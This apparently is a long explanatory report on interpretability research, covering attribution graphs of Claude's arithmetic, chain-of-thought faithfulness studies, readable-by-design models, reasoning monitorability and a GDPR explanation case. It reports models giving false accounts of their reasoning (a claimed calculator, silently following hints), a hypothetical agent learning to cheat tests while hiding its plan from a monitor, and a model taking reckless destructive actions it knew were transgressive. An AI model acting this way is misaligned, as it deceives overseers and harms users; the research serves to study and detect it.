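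A feature, like the neuron in the spam example, adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose a single feature had to be active for every pair of digits that makes 5 and no other pair. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same sum as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four digits appear in the same positions. If the first two totals are above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also be active for a pair that makes 4 or 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, with features for particular combinations of digits.

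Lindsey and colleagues think Claude's written account differs from its computation because Claude learned to explain addition separately from learning to add. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add as training adjusted its weights until it predicted the right numbers. Nothing in that adjustment required the method to match the explanations.

### A more readable copy of the network

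Language models consist mainly of layers of neurons, which process the information at each token, and attention layers, which move information between tokens. Many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated, so researchers may learn little from a list of active neurons. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in the model as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a very large set.

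Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, and the catalogue contains three patterns: "ends in 6" adds 1 to both neurons, "near 60" adds 2 to the first, and "is a year" adds 3 to the second. The sparse autoencoder can reproduce the pair (3, 1) as "ends in 6" plus "near 60". Nobody writes the catalogue. Training finds the patterns by minimising

reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

and researchers then name each one after looking at the texts that activate it. The penalty rises with the number and strength of the active features. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions that copy the model less exactly, much as C did for the spam filter.

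While a sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations it reads, a transcoder reads the input to a layer of neurons and predicts its output, so it can replace the layer. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. Their largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

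The copy is far from perfect. For Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the researchers replaced all the neurons with transcoder features and compared the most likely next token before and after. The tokens matched on 50 percent of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it.

To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the copy's activations differ from the original's, and they hold the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Like a LIME surrogate, it is valid around a single input, and matching the original's output does not prove that it computes that output in the same way.

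### From millions of arrows to a diagram

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the repaired copy computes one output token. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the corrections and the most likely outputs. An arrow from one feature to another has a strength equal to

activation of the first feature × weight of the connection

The values on the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its total before the threshold is applied. In an invented example, "ends in 6" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6, and "ends in 9" has an activation of 1.5 and a weight of 0.8. Multiplying activation by weight gives 1.2 for each, so together they contribute 2.4 to the feature for the combination. If that feature needs a total above 2, it activates with both inputs but not with either one alone.

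Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a pruning algorithm removes the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. It first ignores the arrows' signs and scales them so that those entering each node add up to 1. The influence of one node on another along a route is the product of the arrows on the route. If a feature supplies 40 percent of the input to a second feature, which supplies 50 percent of the input to the output, that route counts for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. With the scaled arrows in a matrix A, the influence over all routes is

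B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers routes of two arrows, A³ routes of three, and so on. The default setting removes about nine nodes in ten, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20 percent.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram, like the one with two paths to 95. The diagram depends on the researchers' labels for the features, which can be wrong. From text examples alone, Ameisen and colleagues first took the feature for "a final 6 plus a final 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5". They corrected this by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see exactly when the feature was active. Researchers can't test every possible case for a feature that concerns, say, refusing a harmful request.

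### Altering features to test the diagram

The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of one group of features at a time in the original model and recorded what changed.

Reversing the features for a final 6 suppressed the last-digit path but left most of the size path intact, and Claude confidently answered 98. The answer was still in the nineties, and its last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a final 9 would give 92, from 6 + 6, but Claude answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. When they reversed the size features instead, the last-digit path worked as before.

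The 98 by itself would not rule out carrying, since 39 + 59 is also 98. The separation of the two paths is better evidence. In the school method, the tens depend on the 1 carried from the ones column, so disturbing the ones would also disturb the tens.

The same features were active in text that contains no sums. In one example, Claude had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, so the "final 6 plus final 9" feature was active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for two final 9s, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. The first feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45.

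Similar tests worked outside arithmetic. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin, and the graph includes features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer became Sacramento. In a medical example, Claude suggested asking a pregnant patient with high blood pressure about visual disturbances. In the graph, this suggestion came from features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt did not name the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common sign of gallbladder disease, which it had also represented as a possible diagnosis.

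### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even the diagrams for those cases show only a small fraction of the model's computation.

Attention causes many of the failures. Asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, Claude chooses the option with 1945. The graph traces the choice to a feature that marks this option as correct, but it doesn't show how the model recognised the right year. That step depends on the model's attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. Other failures occur because the prompt is too unusual for the transcoder. When a user asked for malware in scrambled letters and Claude refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were corrections with no meaning, so nobody could trace the refusal back to those words.

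Features can also matter by being inactive. Claude has features for "cannot answer this question" that are active by default until a familiar name suppresses them. If Claude invents facts about a person, something may have switched these features off, but the graph shows only active features. And features are often narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them.

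Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have since worked together to replicate and extend the method, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring the features of models.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what influenced the answer

Claude explained the sum after answering. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can be part of the computation, so it has a better chance of being faithful. In one of the three examples Lindsey and colleagues examined, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the root of 64, as its text implied. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

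In the third example, the user asked Claude to multiply the same cosine by 5 and claimed to have got 4 by hand. The graph showed Claude working backwards from this hint, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one.

Researchers measure how often this happens by asking many questions with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning, they count the reasoning as unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a planted cue can sway a model without appearing in its chain of thought. In 2025 Anthropic tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which write long chains of thought before they answer. According to *Why Models Know But Don't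 Say* (2026), the models acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25 percent of the time.

Such percentages depend on which judge decides whether the text acknowledges the hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic judge rated 69.7 percent of the reasoning as faithful and another 82.6 percent. It also matters whether a person can see the reasoning or only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers.

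In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in the data around the question, while a complex hint gave it as a calculation that the model had to work out. They counted how often a model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose that wrong answer with no hint.

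For simple hints, the result ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always disclosed them. This is probably because a model that cannot do a calculation in one forward pass has to write it out, where a person or another program can read it. Models may also be less likely to follow a hint once they have to reason about it, and the experiment cannot rule this out.

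The point at which a model needs to write out its reasoning, if there is one, differs between models. On hints that required multiplying large numbers, written reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. A task that forces one model to show its work may therefore not force another to. Most models disclosed hints that they could have worked out silently, and Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made this a habit. Training that rewards a model for getting past a monitor might remove the habit.

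They also followed one open model, OLMo 3, through its training stages. After training on worked examples, it followed hints most often, but its written reasoning was also most open about doing so. It often derived the right answer, identified the conflict with the hint and wrote that it was going with the hint anyway. After the next stage, training on preferences between pairs of answers, it followed hints less often but was more likely to present the hinted answer as its own conclusion.

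Models that work as agents pick up cues from emails and files as well as from the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on questions such as how a county should vote on resettling refugees. Each model also received material that revealed a person's preferences. The researchers counted how many of the answers that followed the preference came with reasoning that stated the decision to tailor the answer.

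Every model stated this less often when the same material came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also stated this less often when inferring the preference from raw messages than when reading it in a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce the gap. Tests that put every hint in the user's message may therefore overstate how much a monitor can learn about an agent.

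### Explaining an output and understanding a mechanism

Claude says it carries the 1, which is not how it computes the sum, but someone who only wants to check that 36 + 59 is 95 can still use that explanation as a proof. An engineer who wants to know which sums Claude will get wrong needs to know about the two paths it actually uses. The table compares the two kinds of work that the report has so far discussed separately.

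| | Explaining an output | Understanding a mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | Why this input led to this output | Which internal parts produce a kind of behaviour, and how they interact |
| Evidence required | The output changes as expected when someone changes the input | Later parts and the output change as expected when someone alters an internal part |
| Audience | Users, affected people, inspectors | Researchers, developers, safety auditors |
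| Cost | Usually some extra runs of the model | Often a second large network to train, and expert analysis of each graph |
| New inputs | Little, except for very similar ones | Behaviour wherever the same parts are at work |

Kästner and Crook, the philosophers who used the example of the apple labelled "phone", argue that a collection of separate explanations does not show how a trained system works as a whole. They think safety requires understanding the whole, and recommend studying AI systems with the strategies biologists use to discover how an organism functions. The philosopher Marcin Rabiza describes this approach as breaking a system into parts, finding the ones responsible for a behaviour, and putting them back together to show how they produce it. In the addition study, the researchers used the transcoder to obtain the parts, the labels and the graph to find the relevant ones,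 and interventions to test whether those parts work together as the diagram implies.

An attribution graph describes the internal causes of a model's output for only one token of one prompt, so it is a local explanation. The researchers made their account of addition more general by running all 10,000 sums and finding the same feature active in citations and tables. They also tried to interpret the connections between features without using any particular prompt. This worked well for addition, but most other connections were hard to interpret, partly because many strongly connected features are never active together.

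A correct graph would be no more useful to the rejected applicant in Broniatowski's example than the model's coefficients. Mechanistic work can still help such people indirectly by showing whether the simpler explanation they receive is true.

### Whether the diagram belongs to the model

More than one mechanism can produce the same behaviour, so the copy might use the wrong one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical model with a known mechanism. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which produced the same outputs but left out the real intermediate steps. The sparsity penalty can encourage this because the shortened version may need fewer active features. The paper also offers preliminary evidence that cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes give sharply different accounts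 of the same behaviour in real language models.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, an ordinary transcoder showed features for the city in a chain seven steps long, while the cross-layer version merged them into the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides any interaction in the model between features for the city and the country.

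Their main reply is that they test predictions on the original model. Across many pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the model. This correlation is good but leaves room for error, and predictions became much worse many layers after a change. The tests on individual diagrams are also lenient, since the researchers usually alter whole groups of features and choose the range of layers with the largest effect.

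Other methods also support this account of addition. Nikankin and colleagues studied neurons instead of transcoder features and also found many rough rules working in parallel. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers and found separate information about size and about repeating patterns such as the last digit. Three different methods are unlikely to produce the same error, but few of the other published graphs have been compared with other methods in this way.

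A more practical objection is that the features may not be useful. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that detectors built from sparse autoencoder features were worse at identifying harmful requests than simple classifiers trained on the model's activations. The team then made the method a lower priority. The result is a serious problem for using features mainly as detectors, but less of a problem for using them to explore a model, because researchers can look through features without knowing what is there, whereas a classifier needs examples of what to find.

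A partial diagram can mislead even when every arrow in it is right, because a reader may assume it is complete. A safety auditor would worry most about the parts left out. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as complete accounts. A diagram can therefore support the claim that Claude worked backwards from a hint, but not the claim that it did nothing else. In the calculator example, the researchers admit that they could not rule out a calculation that their method missed.

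### Reading the neurons directly

If individual neurons were readable after all, researchers would not need a copy or have to worry that it works differently from the original. Cammarata bases his claim that networks are "already clean" on audits of the open model Qwen3-32B. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90 percent have one main job, about 7 percent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He calls the figures preliminary and notes that they depend on what counts as one job.

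He argues that many neurons that look mixed grew from a single idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last cases would think they were unrelated.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in its selectively used neurons to zero, prediction error (loss) rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. From these, a judge model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate a neuron, though the task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description.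 For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.

The 92.2 percent figure leaves out a group of neurons the model uses for every token. When inneratom-ai included them, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons under the same rule, instead of 7.8 percent. This doesn't affect the descriptions of individual neurons, but it more than doubles the share of neurons someone would have to read about to follow one prediction.

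Anthropic's work from November 2026 gives a reason why earlier studies found neurons so confusing. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is the name "John" in both cases (the program is John the Ripper). Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that most of these neurons represent related concepts, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

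In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful. They chose neurons by their activating texts and outputs, without training a new network. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, the same weakness that Google DeepMind had found in sparse autoencoders. They worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour. They also helped auditors find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model. Results from the neurons suggest that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge hide it instead.

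Readable neurons would remove the need for a copy, but researchers would still have to work out how the neurons interact. inneratom-ai counts about 286,000 neurons that could be involved for each token in the largest Gemma 3 model. Most of the evidence also comes from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of Goodfire's techniques to carry over to the leading companies' unpublished designs, but points out that outsiders cannot check. A team that uses such a model over the internet depends on the developer to inspect its neurons.

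## Language models built to be readable inside

The methods used on Claude are meant to find interpretable structure in a network after training. A developer can also train a model to be readable, as Rudin recommends for models that predict from tabular data. This is harder for language models, because a model limited to twenty words or three rules could not write a sentence. A readability constraint has to allow a great many weights and still make some part of the model easier to follow.

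### A network with most of its connections missing

In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron takes input from many places. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes small transformers trained so that most weights are zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, which anyone studying the network can ignore.

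After each small adjustment during training, an extra step keeps the weights furthest from zero in every matrix, positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix holds 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and −0.1 and half may stay, only 0.9 and −0.6 remain. A weight set to zero can return if a later adjustment makes it large enough. The share of weights kept shrinks during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

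The models learned from Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a piece of text in the code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of internal parts and connections, that could do the task with an average loss of 0.15. That loss corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 percent. To find the circuit, a second training procedure learns an on-off switch for every part, penalising both mistakes and the number of parts left on. A part that is off keeps its average activation whatever the prompt, so it passes on no information about the prompt.

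Gao and colleagues also tested the reverse. When they switched off only the circuit, the model's performance on the task collapsed.

The circuit for closing a quotation mark has 12 parts and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. *Detect the mark.* Early in the network, one neuron has a positive activation for either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
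2. *Copy its type.* When the text is about to end, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value a single one.

Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the strength of the signal. If the opening mark has a signal of 5 and ten other tokens have 0, the mark gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 10), or about 94 percent of the attention. The head therefore copies almost exactly the value that represents the mark's type.

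Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects the opening brackets, averages the signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. With invented numbers, a simple list of 10 tokens has an average of 1/10 = 0.1 and a nested list of the same length has 2/10 = 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the circuit would wrongly close only one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model made this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. They had predicted the failure before anyone had seen it, which is good evidence that they understood the circuit.

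The researchers analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Across all 20 tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code about equally well.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its ability and its readability, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the leading models.

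They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between their activations. When they changed the type of quotation mark in the sparse model's activations and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double quotation mark with a single one. The effect was weaker on a second task. As with attribution graphs, it is uncertain how closely the sparse model matches the workings of the ordinary one. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

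### Predictions that pass through named concepts

Someone still has to work out what each part of a sparse model means. In concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, people choose the concepts before training. The network first scores each concept, then computes the answer from those scores alone. For example, a model for knee X-rays might rate severity as 2 × bone spurs + 3 × narrowed joint, so scores of 0.5 and 0.8 would give 1 + 2.4 = 3.4. A doctor who sees no bone spurs could set the first score to zero, which would lower the severity to 2.4. Training requires labels for the concepts as well as for the answers.

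Language models need far more concepts, and no list covers everything that a text might contain. The company Guide Labs tried to solve this with Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and came out in February 2026. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest public language model that is interpretable by design. The company's technical report, by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes a layer just before the output that rewrites the model's activations as a sum:

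activations = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model has 33,732 named concepts and forms about 100,000 unnamed ones during training. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, the score of each possible token divides exactly into contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. For example, "striker" might get 1.5 from the concept "football", 0.6 from an unnamed concept and 0.3 from the remainder, for a total of 2.4.

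The remainder makes this a much weaker constraint than Koh's. It contains whatever the concepts miss, so the concepts and the remainder add up to the original activations, and no information has to pass through a concept. Madsen and colleagues limit the model's reliance on the remainder by randomly dropping it during training. They also tried a version without it, but that model lost so much ability that they kept the remainder.

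To get the names, Guide Labs used a language model to tag 44 million passages, merged the tags into concepts and trained a smaller model to label about 11 billion passages. It then showed people the words most typical of 100 of the concepts. In 55 percent of responses they recognised a clear concept, and in 17 percent they saw only noise. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated how well the names fitted the words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The names are therefore mostly sensible, but some belong to groups of words with no clear meaning.

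### What Steerling-8B can trace

Steerling-8B can list the concepts that contributed most to any passage it writes. The list is faithful in the sense that its numbers are the ones the model added up, but it covers only the last step. An ordinary network computes the concept scores, so a reader can see that "football" raised the score of "striker" but not why the network scored the text high on football. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

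Steerling-8B can also use integrated gradients to trace an output to words in the prompt. The method needs a starting point that represents missing information. Steerling-8B learned to write by filling in hidden tokens, so a hidden token is a familiar starting point, unlike the grey squares that researchers put on X-rays. This is an advantage, but the method also averages over blends of hidden and real tokens, which never occurred in training.

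Finally, the system retrieves passages from the training data that resemble the output. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), described these passages as the data that "drove the output", but Madsen and colleagues claim only that they are similar to it. That similarity depends partly on a different model, which produced the search index.

On standard tests, Steerling-8B scores about as well as some older open models of its size. The table gives average scores on seven tests for the base models and on six tests, some of them the same, for versions further trained to follow instructions.

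| Model | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the table does not show how much of the gap is due to the concept layer. To isolate the layer's effect, Madsen and colleagues trained much smaller models with and without it. They found that the layer reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with model size, but they had to extrapolate from those models to 8 billion parameters. The instruction-trained version is 22 points behind LLaMA3, compared with 8 for the base model.

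The developer reported these scores and most of the figures on readability. In the base model, concepts account for 88 percent of the contributions to token scores. That includes unnamed concepts, so the share a person can read by name is smaller. Guide Labs also reports an AUC of 96.2 percent for detecting named concepts in new text.

### Changing an output through its concepts

If the concepts control the output, changing them should change what the model writes. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes this as a way to repair harmful outputs. For example, an auditor would find the concepts behind instructions for an explosive device and suppress them without retraining the model.

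Madsen and colleagues tested the opposite change, steering the model to add a concept to the text. An AI judge scored the results from 0 to 2 on how strongly they expressed the concept and how well they read. At the end of the main training run, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Naming the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59, which was better overall. About a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers steered. Further training, which included practice in responding to steering, raised the steering scores to 1.25 and 1.06.

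An outside test gave worse results. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Steerling-8B to identify patients who needed urgent help. It caught 47 of 132 dangerous cases written by a doctor and missed 85. They then changed the scores of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of danger. At the best setting, this corrected 17 of the missed cases but made 25 of the correct answers wrong. Changing random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The best setting turned the danger concepts off rather than up, so they probably did not represent danger in any simple way.

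The test is limited evidence about the design. It probably used the base model from February, which was not trained to follow instructions. It also replaced the concept scores directly, while Guide Labs steers by adding a concept's direction in earlier layers. Still, a hospital that wants to correct a model through its concepts has little reason to expect success until it has tested the method on its own cases.

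The same study shows that being able to read information inside a model is not enough to control the model's behavior. In an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, a simple classifier trained on the activations separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98, but the model's own answers identified only 65 of the 144 dangerous cases. The best intervention on those activations corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases and made 4 correct answers wrong.

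### When a named concept carries something else

A concept score can contain information that the concept's name doesn't indicate, which researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Suppose the model scores it 0.6 in texts about men's teams and 0.9 in texts about women's teams. If the output layer gives the concept a weight of 2 for the word "her", the concept adds 1.2 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. The list of contributions would correctly show 1.8 for "sports", and setting the concept to zero would remove exactly 1.8, but a reader would not know that part of the number reflects gender. An employer who suppressed every concept with "gender" in its name would leave this one in place.

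Leakage arises because training rewards the model for predicting words, so its concept scores can come to carry any extra information that helps with prediction. Madsen and colleagues counter this by replacing the scores with labels of 0 or 1, which cannot carry the extra information. They do this every time at first, then half the time, and phase it out in the last part of training because no labels are available when people use the model. After that, the main protection is a penalty for scores that disagree with the labels.

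None of the four readability measures that Guide Labs tracks directly tests for leakage. A team could test for it by taking only texts labelled "sports" and trying to guess, from the "sports" score alone, whether each text is about men or women. If the guesses were better than chance, the score would be leaking information about gender. The team would have to repeat the test for every sensitive attribute and every concept that matters for the decision.

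### Leaving the written reasoning informative

A chain of thought is already in words, so developers do not have to name its parts. Their design choice is whether to train the model in ways that keep the text informative. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe monitoring this text as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. The authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but their position paper does not bind those companies.

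*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises the argument that a monitor can look for an intention to misbehave in a model's written reasoning. Today's models reason in ordinary language, and they need the written steps on hard enough tasks. Developers could lose this ability to monitor models if they changed what they reward in training, or built models that reason in activations instead of words.

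Penalising a model for what its reasoning contains can teach it to hide its plans. In a hypothetical example, a coding agent gets 1 point if its program passes the tests and loses 1 point if a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. Honest work passes 40 percent of the time, for an average of 0.4 points. Cheating earns 0 points if the agent writes down the plan and 1 point if it doesn't. Training therefore favours cheating without mentioning it, so the monitor finds fewer plans to cheat even as the agent cheats more. To keep the reasoning informative, developers have to stop penalising its content, even when that content is bad.

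In *Steerling-8B*, a forum user similarly objected to Guide Labs that training a model's concepts to match labels might only make the model look readable. Steerling-8B computes its output partly from the concept scores, so the scores affect the output whatever they mean, though their names may be wrong. A chain of thought, by contrast, may have no effect on the answer.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that explicitly rewarding informative reasoning made models easier to monitor, including models whose reasoning had previously become less informative. The gains were also associated with more faithful reasoning. The paper distinguishes cases where the reasoning omits relevant information from cases where it is hard to understand or the monitor makes a mistake. Omission is the most serious, because a better monitor cannot make up for it. It is still uncertain whether the gains would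 survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

Developers can easily track some aspects of how well a model's written reasoning can be monitored. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes asking a capable language model to grade the reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). Neither grade shows that the model being graded used those steps. Newer models may also need written reasoning less. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites their growing ability to solve problems without it as a reason to doubt the future of monitoring, and Lindsey's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 supports this concern.

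### Amodei's goal for 2027

The leading developers have not adopted sparse weights or named concepts for their main models, so researchers still have to inspect those models with methods applied after training. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the tool he wanted to an MRI scan, which doctors use to diagnose a disease and then to check whether treatment is working. He wanted it to find tendencies to lie or seek power, and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards.

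The goal was more ambitious than Amodei's own forecast. He bet strongly that sometime between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI. He wanted to move faster because he thought extremely powerful systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

He gave no test for "reliably" or "most". He does describe an experiment in which one team deliberately put a fault into a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic could turn this into a test by repeating it with many kinds of fault and counting how many the teams find with these tools but miss without them. The results would still provide little evidence about faults that nobody thought to plant.

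As of December 2026, published evidence falls well short of the goal. Researchers can explain particular behaviours and sometimes find hidden ones, but the neurons that Shone and Dunlap tested were worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on examples. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its main aim from fully understanding networks to doing work that can help with safety sooner.

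### Internal evidence in release decisions

Amodei thought it was too early for governments to mandate such scans, because nobody could say what a law should require. He wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. They can do this in, for example, a system card, the report on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes with the model.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards include evidence from inside its models. In June, the company released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. The system card states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goals. According to Anthropic, interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Its behaviour alone would not have shown whether it recognised the harm.

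Anthropic released the model despite the finding. Internal evidence helped to explain a known problem, but Anthropic based the alignment summary in its launch announcement on an automated assessment of the model's behaviour. That assessment found a low level of misaligned actions, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training of the models it covers, and their alignment assessment. It also lists ways this conclusion could be wrong. For example, the models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, or might recognise more often than it believes that they are being tested. A reliable way to scan a model's internals would greatly reduce both doubts.

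In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, and released the new models. A card for Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the card's section on alignment risk as an update to the earlier assessment.

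## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

Developers largely decide what to publish about the inside of a model, but in the European Union a customer whom a company turns away because of an automated score can demand an explanation. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had concluded from an automated assessment that she could not be relied on to pay.

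### An explanation that contradicted the refusal

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her this information. The agency had already told her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It went to court, arguing that anything more was a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court found that what it had told her was not enough for her to understand how it had arrived at its prediction.

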